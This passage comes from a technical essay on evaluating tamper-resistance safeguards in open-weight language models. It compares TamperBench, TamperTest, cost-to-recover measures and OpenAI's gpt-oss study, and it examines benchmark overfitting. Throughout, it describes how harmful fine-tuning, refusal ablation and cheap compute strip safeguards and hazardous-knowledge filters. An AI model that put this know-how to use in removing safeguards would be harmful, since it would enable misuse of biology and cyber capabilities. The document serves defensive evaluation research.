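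Without such a minimum, a developer could benefit from damaging the model. If the leaderboard counted an attack only when the tampered model kept 90% of the undefended model's MMLU score, or 59.1% here, an attack on TAR version 2 that left its general ability unchanged could never count, because that model scores 55.0% before any attack. Measuring the loss from the defended checkpoint avoids this, but then the attacker's model can be even weaker than the one the developer released. In tests by Zloczower and colleagues, the harmfulness of a Zephyr model defended with VAA never rose above 0.069, but its general ability was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. VAA may be a good defence, or the model may just be worse at answering anything.

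The fourth rule requires a test on harmless questions close to the hazardous field. General tests contain too few of these to reveal damage like TAR's. A person or a language model should grade the answers, because a fluent answer to a different question would score well on perplexity alone. The equivalent test for refusal safeguards uses harmless requests that sound dangerous. On one such set, SEAM wrongly refused 16% of the requests, compared with 24% for the undefended model.

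Finally, the testing program should issue automatic warnings. Most of the signs in this table take little extra work to record, because evaluators run the attacks anyway.

| Sign | Possible explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's error jumps early in training | The attack damages the model before it can learn | TAR |
| Gradients become tiny and the error stops changing | The attack is stuck, as with a masked image classifier | RepNoise |
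| Results vary widely between seeds | The safeguard fails whenever training happens to go well | TAR |
| The ability returns after training on unrelated text | The defence hid the ability | RepNoise |
| An attack without training beats fine-tuning | The defence obstructs training only | SEAM, as retrained by Kuo and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on harmless tasks fails too | The defence blocks all training | SpecDef |
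| A longer attack does more harm than a shorter one | The shorter attack stopped too soon to settle the matter | Defences that only delayed the rise in harmfulness in tests by Zloczower and colleagues |

The last warning adapts a check from image classification, where doubling the number of attack steps should not make the attack more successful. Zloczower and colleagues attacked six defences on four models at three learning rates, training for three full passes through the attack data each time. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness usually rose during the first pass, but some defences delayed the rise, so a short attack could have made them look successful. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

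An average can hide variation between seeds. If five runs of an attack give hazard scores of 0.26, 0.31, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.64, the attack failed twice and succeeded three times, but the mean of 0.48 looks like partial protection.

Some warnings will be false alarms. For example, a model that lacks some knowledge may start with a high error on it, so the program should look for errors that rise during training rather than any high error. The maintainers could set the thresholds by running the same attacks on undefended models and flagging only behaviour well outside the range seen in those models. A weakness could still be hidden in an unflagged entry in a way nobody has thought to check.

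### What strict rules might exclude

These rules would keep TAR out of the main ranking, and probably SpecDef too, although researchers have learned a great deal from both. A new kind of defence is likely to have flaws at first, such as a large loss of general ability or unstable training, which a later version may fix. A method that fails alone may also be useful as a component, since SpecDef worked at lower strength when Rosati and colleagues combined it with TAR. Developers who expect rejection may keep to small variations on methods that already pass.

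The maintainers can avoid most of this by listing such entries in a separate table, with all their scores and the reason for each flag. Outsiders could still download and attack them. A developer who thinks a flag is wrong could submit an adaptive attack aimed at the suspected fault, and the maintainers could move the entry to the main table if the defence held. Releasing the weights should be the only absolute requirement for entry, because nobody else can check the claim without them. The separate table would carry less prestige, and some developers would object to being listed there, but that seems less harmful than ranking a defence highly because it broke the attacks.

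## Scoring by the worst harm an attacker achieves

Maintainers need a number to rank the defences that pass the entry rules. TamperBench ranks a model by the most harm that any attack in the suite achieved without ruining the model.

### The formula and its two summaries

Let a(m, h) be the model that results when attack a, with settings h, changes model m. Let s be a model's hazard score, u its score for general ability, and d the largest share of that ability the attacker may lose. The worst-case hazard score under a suite S is

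W(m) = max s(a(m, h)) over all attacks a in S and all settings h tried,

subject to u(a(m, h)) ≥ (1 − d) · u(m).

The second line is the utility constraint. In TamperBench, s is StrongREJECT, u is MMLU-Pro and d is 0.1, so a model that starts at 50% must still score at least 45% after the attack. If every trial violates the constraint, W(m) should be the hazard score of the original model, because an attacker can always leave the weights unchanged.

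Hossain and colleagues also publish the average of the scores from each malicious attack's most harmful permitted trial. A developer about to release weights mainly needs the maximum, since attackers can try every attack and share the most effective one. The average is closer to the harm done by someone who picks one attack without knowing which is strongest, then tunes it well.

The average and maximum harm scores across attacks can differ a lot. In the first version of TamperBench, the defence CRL lowered the average by 0.25 compared with the undefended model, but the maximum by only 0.01. Most attacks did worse against CRL, but at least one worked almost as well as before. One person using that attack could publish the resulting model for everybody else.

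The average also depends on how many similar attacks the suite contains. Suppose two attacks on a defence score 0.2 and a third scores 0.9, which gives an average of 0.43. If the maintainers add two near-copies of the third attack, the average rises to 0.62, although the defence hasn't changed and the maximum is still 0.9.

### Can such similar scores rank anything?

Every worst-case score is above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all score between 0.86 and 0.90, so the scores provide very little basis for a ranking.

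Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 questions are enough to estimate a StrongREJECT score to within 0.046 with 90% confidence in the worst case. For a model that scores 0.88, the margin is at most about 0.03. For the difference between two such models' scores, it is about 0.04 if their errors are independent. The range from 0.86 to 0.90 is therefore about as wide as the uncertainty in a single comparison. Comparing the models question by question would reduce this uncertainty, because they all answer the same questions, but it would not remove the variation between training seeds.

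The scoring method is only part of the problem, since these models all lose their safeguards under attack and should therefore have similar scores. A leaderboard could list them as tied and rank one above another only when the gap between their scores is larger than the differences between repeated attacks. It could also show how much each defence lowers the score compared with the original undefended model. On current evidence, most entries would be tied, which is more useful to a developer than a ranking produced mostly by chance.

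### What happens without the utility constraint

Without the constraint, the trial that cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18% would have counted. In the first version of the benchmark, the most harmful full fine-tuning trial on a model defended with ReFAT lowered the model's score from 40% to zero.

A badly damaged model can still score well on StrongREJECT, even though the benchmark marks down vague or unconvincing answers, probably in part because the questions are easy. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, and that moderately capable models could answer too. A model can lose most of its ability to reason about university-level problems and still write a detailed reply to one of these.

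The choice of limit affects the score, as these invented trials on a model that starts at 50% show.

| Trial | Hazard score | General ability after the attack | Permitted under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 49% | any limit |
| B | 0.78 | 46% | any limit |
| C | 0.84 | 41% | a 20% limit, or none |
| D | 0.90 | 20% | no limit |

The worst-case score is 0.78 with a 10% limit, 0.84 with a 20% limit and 0.90 with no limit. In the actual TamperBench results, raising the limit from 10% to 20% also increased the measured harm, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Removing the limit often produced the highest scores, but the models lost more ability.

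Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack need not always preserve general ability. Someone who wants a model to write abusive messages may not care whether it can still do chemistry. The researchers keep the limit on lost ability mainly to stop the search from exploiting the safety test. Any single limit is partly arbitrary, so a leaderboard should publish the scores for 10%, 20% and no limit together. This takes no extra training, because the maintainers can apply each limit to the same finished trials.

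### The published TAR checkpoint

The constraint works badly when a defence has already damaged the model. Hossain and colleagues got these results when they tested the TAR weights that Tamirisa and colleagues had released.

| | Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro before any attack | 45% | 18% |
| Lowest MMLU-Pro score permitted after an attack | 40.5% | 16.2% |
| MMLU-Pro answers without a letter, before any attack | 0% | 22% |
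| Replies graded as refusals, averaged over malicious attacks | 10% | 38% |

TAR's worst-case hazard score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but the attacker who achieved it started with a much weaker model. A tampered TAR model could satisfy the constraint with an MMLU-Pro score of 17%, while a tampered version of the undefended model would fail with 40%. This is because the constraint limits only the damage done by the attack and doesn't count the 27 points that the defence had already removed.

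TAR lost some of those points because it often wrote out an option in words instead of giving its letter, which the scoring program marked as wrong. When a language model graded the answers, TAR's score rose to 24%, still far below the 40% or more that the other four published defences kept.

The higher refusal rate suggests that TAR preserves some refusals under attack, but it may also include useless answers. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods of grading harmful answers, the StrongREJECT instructions require the grader to treat irrelevant or unspecific replies as refusals. TAR often produced nonsense in the tests by Qi and colleagues, so someone would have to read the replies to find out how many were real refusals.

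Two defences that Hossain and colleagues applied themselves, T-Vaccine and CTRL, did even more damage, reducing the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama-3 8B models from about 40% to about 8%. A 10% limit then requires the tampered model to score at least 7.2%, which is below the score expected from random guessing, so the limit no longer excludes anything. CTRL rewrites training data into more predictable text, but this may not have caused the damage, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data had a similar effect.

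The entry rule proposed earlier, that a defended model must keep 90% of the undefended model's ability, would close this gap. If an attack could then remove at most 10% of the defended model's ability, any tampered model that counted would keep at least 81% of the undefended model's score. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that is about 36% on MMLU-Pro, twice what TAR scores before any attack.

### What a high StrongREJECT score means

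The three parts of the StrongREJECT score show where the remaining differences come from. After malicious attacks, the grader counted 10% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies as refusals. It gave the model an average of 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these become 0.955 and 0.938, and the formula gives

(1 − 0.10) × (0.955 + 0.938) / 2 = 0.85,

which matches the average that Hossain and colleagues report. The quality ratings are so close to the maximum that a much more capable model could hardly improve on them. Even if it never refused, a model with these ratings would score only 0.95. Among models that write fluently, StrongREJECT therefore mostly measures willingness to answer, and a tampered model with 8 billion parameters can score as high as one that could give an attacker far more help. Very small models are an exception, because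 their answers are noticeably worse.

The choice between StrongREJECT's two graders also matters. TamperBench's main results use the large one, GPT-4o-mini. The small one was trained on the large one's scores, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent graders.

Souly and colleagues checked both against people, using the median of five human ratings for each of 1,361 replies.

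| | Large grader | Small grader |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all replies | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| Average error, replies that people rated above zero | 0.196 | 0.244 |
| Average score for replies that people rated zero | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| Average bias, all replies | +0.012 | −0.023 |

The low overall errors somewhat understate how inaccurate the graders would be after a successful weight attack. The figures imply that people rated about three quarters of the replies as completely harmless, and both graders score those well. After a successful attack, most replies are harmful, so the errors of 0.196 and 0.244 are more relevant. Many of these errors will cancel out over 313 questions, but a consistent bias will not. Calculations from the table suggest that the large grader underrated the harmful replies by about 0.07 on average and the small one by about 0.2.

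This would help explain why the small grader gives lower scores in TamperBench. After malicious attacks, the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged 0.82 to 0.85 with the large grader, while the Llama and Qwen models of that size averaged 0.69 to 0.76 with the small one. The small grader's wider spread might look better on a leaderboard, but it could come from the grader's errors rather than real differences between the models.

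*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about automatic grading. It compares four other graders with human labels on replies to jailbreak attacks and finds that the graders often do little better than chance when the attack or the model changes. People also labeled 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's small grader had scored above 0.5, and by the paper's counts they considered only 1,437 harmful. The percentages printed next to those counts are swapped.

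These results probably exaggerate the problem for weight attacks. The test was unusually hard because it included only harmless replies that a grader had already mistaken for harmful ones. One of the attacks also makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it has many chances to find a reply that a grader will misjudge in this way. After successful harmful fine-tuning, there are fewer harmless replies to misjudge. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted three refusals before a low-rank attack and none after it, but they did not check whether the answers were practically useful.

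A sweep has a similar weakness, however, because it runs hundreds of trials and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. It may therefore choose a model whose style the grader overrates. *HarmMetric Eval* rates StrongREJECT's written criteria as the best of the prompt-based methods it tested, but finds that such graders tend to overrate replies that promise instructions and then give none. New questions would not correct this error if the same grader marked them. The maintainers should use a different grader for the final score and have people read a sample of the replies. If the grader calls 90 of 100 replies harmful and people agree with 80% of those judgments, the corrected figure is 72.

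Scores on other safety tests correlate only partly with StrongREJECT scores, from 0.54 for Policy-Eval, which grades answers against companies' usage policies, to 0.71 for JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. These correlations cover mild to severe tampering, so they would probably be lower among models that all score between 0.86 and 0.90.

### OpenAI's comparison with other available models

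Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI set out to estimate its "differential harm", the harmful ability that the release would add to what people could already get. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They compared the tampered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

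Further training brought the refusal rate close to zero without reducing general ability, so a competent attacker can meet a 10% utility constraint. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tampered model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The biology results were mixed.

| Test | Tampered gpt-oss against the open-weight models | Against o3 |
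|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | about equal to Kimi K2 | one point higher |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | lower |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | no clear difference from any of the three | lower |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | clearly higher than all three | lower |

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The tampered model scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and OpenAI considered the results when deciding to publish the weights.

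The tampered gpt-oss almost never refused and kept its general ability, so it would presumably have scored near the top of the StrongREJECT scale, like every model in TamperBench. Someone reading that score would conclude that the safeguard had failed, while someone reading OpenAI's study would conclude that the release was fairly safe. Both can be right, because a failed safeguard adds little danger if the model can do no more than others already available.

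The comparison may overstate how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Their attack may also have been weaker than the strongest possible, since they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had restricted the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

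A relative measure can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If ten releases in a row each score three points above the best model already available, each adds only a little, but the last scores 30 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues make the same argument for also considering absolute risk.

A leaderboard could not spend millions of dollars attacking each entry, but it could borrow part of this approach. The maintainers could run a few tests of practical biology and cybersecurity on the most harmful permitted version of each model, and print the results beside those of current open-weight models, with dates. These results would help someone deciding whether to release a particular model. They would be less useful for comparing defences, because a small model will do badly on such tests whether or not its safeguard works.

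## Scoring by what it costs to remove the safeguard

A worst-case score records how harmful a model became, but not how much effort the attack took. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, then a defence can only increase that effort, and a leaderboard should try to measure it. The usual measure, called the cost to recover, is the smallest attack budget that restores the harmful behaviour or knowledge to a set level.

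### The cost-to-recover curve

Suppose the maintainers run every attack in the suite at several budgets, counted here in fine-tuning steps. For each budget they keep the most harmful result that satisfies the utility constraint. If s is the hazard score and c(a, h) is the cost of attack a with settings h, the curve for model m is

H(b) = max s(a(m, h)) over all attacks a and settings h with c(a, h) ≤ b,

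and the cost to recover a hazard level τ is

C(τ) = the smallest b for which H(b) ≥ τ.

The worst-case score and the cost to recover are each a single point on the curve of hazard score against budget. The worst-case score is the curve's height at the largest budget the sweep allowed. The cost to recover is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches a given hazard score.

H never falls as the budget grows, because an attacker with 1,000 steps can stop after 300. The hazard score can still fall during a single attack, and Dahlgren and Muhamed saw some models partly recover midway through fine-tuning.

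Evaluators could save the model at intervals during one long run and score each copy, but this would probably understate the harm possible with few training steps. Many training programs lower the learning rate gradually until the run ends, so a 1,000-step run interrupted at step 300 is a weaker attack than one planned for 300 steps. Separate runs of each length avoid this problem. Adding 40 runs each of 100, 300 and 1,000 steps to 40 runs of 3,000 steps increases the training by only 47%, but quadruples the number of models to score.

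### Two defences that change places

Two hypothetical defences both start with a hazard score of 0.10. Defence A holds for 400 steps and then collapses, while Defence B half fails at step 50 and stays there.

| Attack budget, in steps | Hazard score, defence A | Hazard score, defence B | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | tied |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.45 | A |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.45 | A |
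| 500 | 0.85 | 0.45 | B |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.45 | B |

A leaderboard that tests with 300 attack steps ranks A first, and one that tests with 1,000 ranks B first. Scoring by the number of steps an attack needs has the same problem, because the ranking depends on the target hazard score. Reaching 0.4 takes 50 steps against B and just over 400 against A, so A looks better. Reaching 0.8 also takes just over 400 steps against A, but no attack on B reaches it within 1,000, so B looks better.

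Averaging over the whole attack doesn't settle the ranking either, because the order depends on how long the test runs. Over 500 steps, A averages 0.25 and B about 0.42. Over 1,000 steps, A averages 0.55 and B about 0.43. The order changes at about 706 steps.

Hossain and colleagues in effect measured two points on such a curve. One of the defences they tuned was the simplified version of TAR from the T-Vaccine code. It lowered the hazard score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22 against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, but the score was at least 0.82 after a full-strength low-rank attack. The weak attack also used only 2% harmful data, so the attacks differ in more than length, and describing an attack budget may take more than one number.

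### TamperTest's integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed's TamperTest, which they presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tries to put the whole course of an attack into one number. They point out that a model which stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. TamperTest therefore fine-tunes a model for 500 steps and tests it at the start and after every 100 steps, which gives six measurements. The score at step t is

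TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t).

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, on the science questions in ARC, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The tamper resistance integral adds up these scores over an attack of T steps:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt.

With T at 500, this formula would give values of around 70 to 180 for the models Dahlgren and Muhamed tested. The published values run from 0.145 to 0.358, so they must have divided the integral by T to get an average. They then average the result over four attacks.

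Multiplying the two parts at each step prevents a model from doing well by being safe at one time and capable at another. It also penalises a defence that makes the model useless. These are the results for the 11 models:

| Rank | Model | Defence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | none | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | none | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B | latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
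| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | circuit breakers | 0.297 |
| 7–10 | four smaller models | none | 0.194–0.284 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

It is odd that an undefended model, Phi-3-Mini, tops a ranking of tamper resistance. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Microsoft's use of carefully chosen synthetic training text may have worked like data filtering. A simpler explanation is that the formula rewards general ability. If two models both get half the biology questions wrong throughout, but one averages 70% on the general tests and the other 60%, they score 0.35 and 0.30. That gap is twice the one between first and second place, and it has nothing to do with safeguards. Dividing each model's capability by that of its undefended original would remove most of this effect.

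TAR's last place is also hard to interpret. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. TAR probably often failed to name one of the options, as it did in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, which would lower its capability score (0.144) too. A model that always guessed would get an overall score of about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, higher than TAR's and nearly equal to that of the model in tenth place. The paper gives TAR's overall score as 0.145 in its table and 0.161 in its text, but TAR comes last with either.

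Small gaps between scores in this table mean little. Each test has only 100 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of five percentage points. For a typical model here, that produces an error of about 0.03 in the final score. Repeating the test six times barely helps, since the questions stay the same. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but third and sixth place are only 0.024 apart. Halving the number of examples per training step lowered the score of the undefended Llama 3.1 8B from 0.314 to 0.292, which would drop it below sixth place. The top defended model, which was built on an earlier version of Llama, beat Llama 3.1 8B by 0.005.

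TamperTest's attacks also have fixed settings, so a defence that merely makes those settings unsuitable would get full credit. The curve H uses the best attack found at each budget, so such a defence would get credit only if no other attack in the sweep worked.

### Measuring how fast a model relearns

Researchers who study unlearning have for years measured how hard it is to recover what a model was made to forget. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes relearn time, the number of passes through the removed data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy. A related measure, the Anamnesis Index, divides this time by the time needed by a model that never saw the data. A value near 1 suggests that the knowledge is gone, and a value far below 1 suggests that some of it remained.

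The index counts a model as recovered when it comes within a set margin of the original accuracy. This would be useful on a leaderboard, because recovery curves often flatten near the top. If the hazard score is rising by 0.01 per 100 steps, a measurement error of 0.02 changes the measured number of steps to recovery by 200.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) published recovery curves for several defences in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to leave them without knowledge of biology. Their method, SGTM, directs what the model learns from biology articles into a small reserved group of weights, then sets those weights to zero. They compared it with two filters and with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to match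 one trained on everything.

| Defence | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM and the stricter filter tie on the number of steps needed to recover the removed knowledge, but the full curves show that SGTM was ahead for the first 150 steps and then lost its lead. If the stricter filter stands in for a model that never saw the data, a version of the Anamnesis Index for RMU is 50 steps divided by 350, or about 0.14.

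Glarou and Jaggi used the same kind of measure in their study of medical knowledge, but got very different amounts. For their models with about a billion parameters, filtering alone took 0.10 million tokens to undo and RMU took 0.15 million. Their own method, which suppresses the subject during pretraining, took 2.09 million, or 20 times as many as filtering. The model was therefore harder to teach than one that had never been trained on the material, so the defence must have done more than remove knowledge. But Glarou and Jaggi concede that the budgets are small in absolute terms, since even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of what the model was trained on in pretraining.

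Filtering took at least 85 million tokens to undo in Shilov and colleagues' study but 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, because the studies used different attacks and targets. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest attack on each model. Shilov and colleagues' attack used 260,000 biology tokens per step, so its first step alone used more text than Glarou and Jaggi's whole attack on filtering. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the model predicted medical papers, and the attacker may have gained a lot just by teaching the model their distinctive style. The suppressed model took nine times as many tokens to reach that target as one with finer, word-by-word filtering, but its advantage on medical question sets disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Token counts from different studies are therefore not comparable, and the ratio between two models' counts may hold only for the test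 that produced it.

Some studies express resistance as a slowdown in pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a slowdown of more than 7,000 times for word-by-word filtering and about 30 times for removing whole documents. The first figure means that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one on the unwanted subject with less than 1/7,000 of the pretraining compute, not that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much fine-tuning. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, word-by-word filtering only about doubled the effort needed to recover the unwanted capability, compared with removing documents.

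### What 10,000 steps cost

O'Brien and colleagues used the largest budget in this literature, 10,000 steps, to attack their filtered models. They made two passes through the WMDP collection of biology text, about 305 million tokens in all, and ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with low-rank adapters. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one.

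On multiple-choice questions chosen to be hard to guess, the unfiltered model got about 44% right and one of the filtered models about 34%, so an attacker had only about 10 percentage points to recover. Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, got 65%. A larger gap between the filtered and unfiltered models would have made a stronger test.

The maintainers should record the result as "not recovered within 10,000 steps by these attacks" and lower the figure if someone finds an attack that succeeds in fewer steps. Rosati and colleagues' 126-step attack may already be one, if the model really learned biology from it.

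Whether 10,000 steps is a lot depends on the unit.

- **Steps** are easy to count but vary in size. O'Brien and colleagues ran ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues, but with 16 examples in each instead of 64, so the model processed only two and a half times as many examples.
- **Tokens** fix that problem but can mean two things. Shilov and colleagues count only biology tokens, although half their attack text was about other subjects. Their 92 million tokens describe the data an attacker has to find, and the model processed about twice as many.
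- **Compute** allows comparisons with pretraining. The filtered models read 550 billion tokens in training, about 1,800 times as many as in the attack. An attacker who had to spend as much as the original developer would do better to train a new model, so pretraining sets a rough ceiling on what any safeguard can cost to remove.
- **Money** is the easiest unit for outsiders to understand. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $6 an hour, that is about $200.
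- **Skill** has no obvious unit. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anybody able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the code and expertise to run thousands more, so it matters mainly at the start.

Removing the best-tested safeguard in the field takes $200 of computing, which would stop almost nobody who had the right text and knew how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think good training data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That estimate may be too high, because the $200,000 also paid for experts to write the test questions, and much of the text is existing scientific papers. Still, the data could easily cost an attacker more than the computing.

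Defences that look similar when measured in steps can also differ in how easily an attacker can get the data needed to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The filtered models learned nothing hazardous from it, but circuit breakers, which leave the knowledge in the model, quickly stopped working. An attacker can therefore undo circuit breakers with freely available text. A leaderboard should record what kind of text each attack needed, because step counts alone would not show this difference.

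Dollar figures need a date and a statement of what they include. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.4 every year, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost about $3,600 in three years, and the weights would still be public. Searching for good settings over forty runs at $200 each costs $8,000, but once somebody publishes the settings, the next attacker pays for only one run. The maintainers should therefore list the cost of the search and the cost of the final run separately. How these costs grow with model size is mostly an open question.

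### The safe rating as a model

Qi and colleagues' comparison with burglary ratings for safes suggests how to state such a result. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, a safe fails the TL-15 test if the two testers open its door or make a hole of at least six square inches. Each part of the test has a counterpart for models.

| Part of the claim | TL-15 | A possible equivalent for a model |
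|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Two skilled testers | Evaluators who know how the defence works |
| Tools | A fixed list | One version of the attack suite |
| Limit | 15 minutes of working time | 1,000 steps per run and 40 runs per attack |
| Failure | An open door or a large enough hole | A hazard score above 0.5 with general ability mostly intact |
| Part tested | The door | Refusals, or one field of knowledge |

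The testers know the safe's design in advance. In the very similar 30-minute test, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, they have the manufacturing plans and can take the safe apart beforehand. To rate models fairly, evaluators would likewise need the paper, the code and time to study both.

Buyers can misread the rating in ways that also apply to models. Dean Safe, another retailer, explains that TL-15 covers the door but not the body, and that the clock stops whenever the testers change tools. The 15 minutes leave out preparation, much as the cost of a final training run leaves out the search for settings. Safe and Vault Store warns that most burglars would take longer than the rated time because they lack the testers' knowledge and equipment.

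The comparison fails in one important respect, because a burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next, so 15 minutes of resistance protects every owner, while an attacker who removes a model's safeguard only has to publish the result once. The cost to recover therefore matters mostly for the first attacker willing to share, who may well be among the most skilled and best funded. That is a reason to test at large budgets even if most attackers have small ones.

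### Who needs the curve

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the whole curve, because they don't know what future attackers will be able to spend and can't take the weights back. Researchers comparing defences need it too, because otherwise they would miss cases like A and B, where one defence is better against casual attackers and the other against determined ones.

A company that downloads a model to build a customer-service assistant knows roughly how many steps of harmless fine-tuning it will run, so it needs only the hazard score after that many steps. A regulator or large buyer that wants to set a minimum standard may prefer a pass-or-fail rating like TL-15.

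Sorting the leaderboard by the hazard score at the largest budget would be a sensible default, since that budget is the hardest test and the closest to what the first attacker to remove the safeguard and share the model could do. The maintainers could print the scores at 100, 300 and 1,000 steps beside it and let readers sort by any of them.

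## Defences fitted to a fixed set of attacks

Developers will try to improve whichever score the maintainers sort by. If they know which attacks a leaderboard runs, they can build a defence that stops those attacks and little else. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) express this worry as an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": whatever attack an evaluator picks, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Scores on a public suite could therefore improve much faster than resistance to attacks outside it.

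### How a defence comes to fit a suite

Some developers train on the attacks themselves, as TAR does by simulating fine-tuning, and this can produce real resistance. *RobustBench* reported in 2021 that its best entries were still variants of adversarial training, which trains a classifier on an attack much like those in AutoAttack. These entries also did well against other attacks, probably because every image attack has to stay within the same limit ε. Weight attacks share no such limit, and fine-tuning, refusal ablation and quantization change a model in very different ways. Casper and colleagues point out that existing tamper-resistance methods each train against only a narrow class of attacks.

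Other developers never train on the suite but use it to choose settings. They make many versions of a defence, attack each one and release the best. Suppose the versions differ in general resistance, which changes the hazard score against every attack by a standard deviation of 0.03. They also differ in quirks that matter only to the suite's attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the two are independent, the suite score has a standard deviation of

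√(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of 20 versions beats a typical one by about 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.093. General resistance accounts for 36% of that gain (0.03² / 0.05²), so the released version is only 0.034 better than a typical one against unseen attacks.

Selective publication has a similar effect even if nobody tunes a defence to the suite. Suppose researchers try 100 defences, of which 10 work. The suite passes those 10 and wrongly passes nine of the other 90. If researchers publish only what passes, readers see 19 defences that passed, nine of which don't work. Every team has reported its result honestly, so checking the papers one by one would not reveal the problem.

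### Thirteen image defences

Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defences that had all appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. By 2020 nearly all developers of such defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence and did not change it to suit the new one. An attack reused in this way is no longer adaptive, so these developers were in effect testing against a fixed suite.

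| Defence | Developers' figure | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% robust accuracy | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | 30% robust accuracy | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | 55% robust accuracy | 37% |

The Odds are Odd proposes a defence fitted to existing attacks. It detects adversarial pictures by traces that standard attacks leave. PGD makes the classifier unusually confident in its wrong answer, while attacks that minimise the change to a picture produce pictures that a little random noise pushes into another class. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its class scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from a different class, and the defence then detected at most 17% of the attacks. When they also made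 the altered pictures stable under noise, it detected none.

Asymmetrical adversarial training was a harder case because its developers seemed to have done everything right, including designing an attack for their own defence. But that attack optimised a slightly wrong objective and wasted much of the change it was allowed to make to the image. Developers can therefore overestimate a defence without any tuning or selective reporting.

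Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different strategies, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. But they reported every defence they selected, and the developers of 12 confirmed the results. No single attack would have worked on all 13. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the same defences. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect adversarial images, such as The Odds are Odd.

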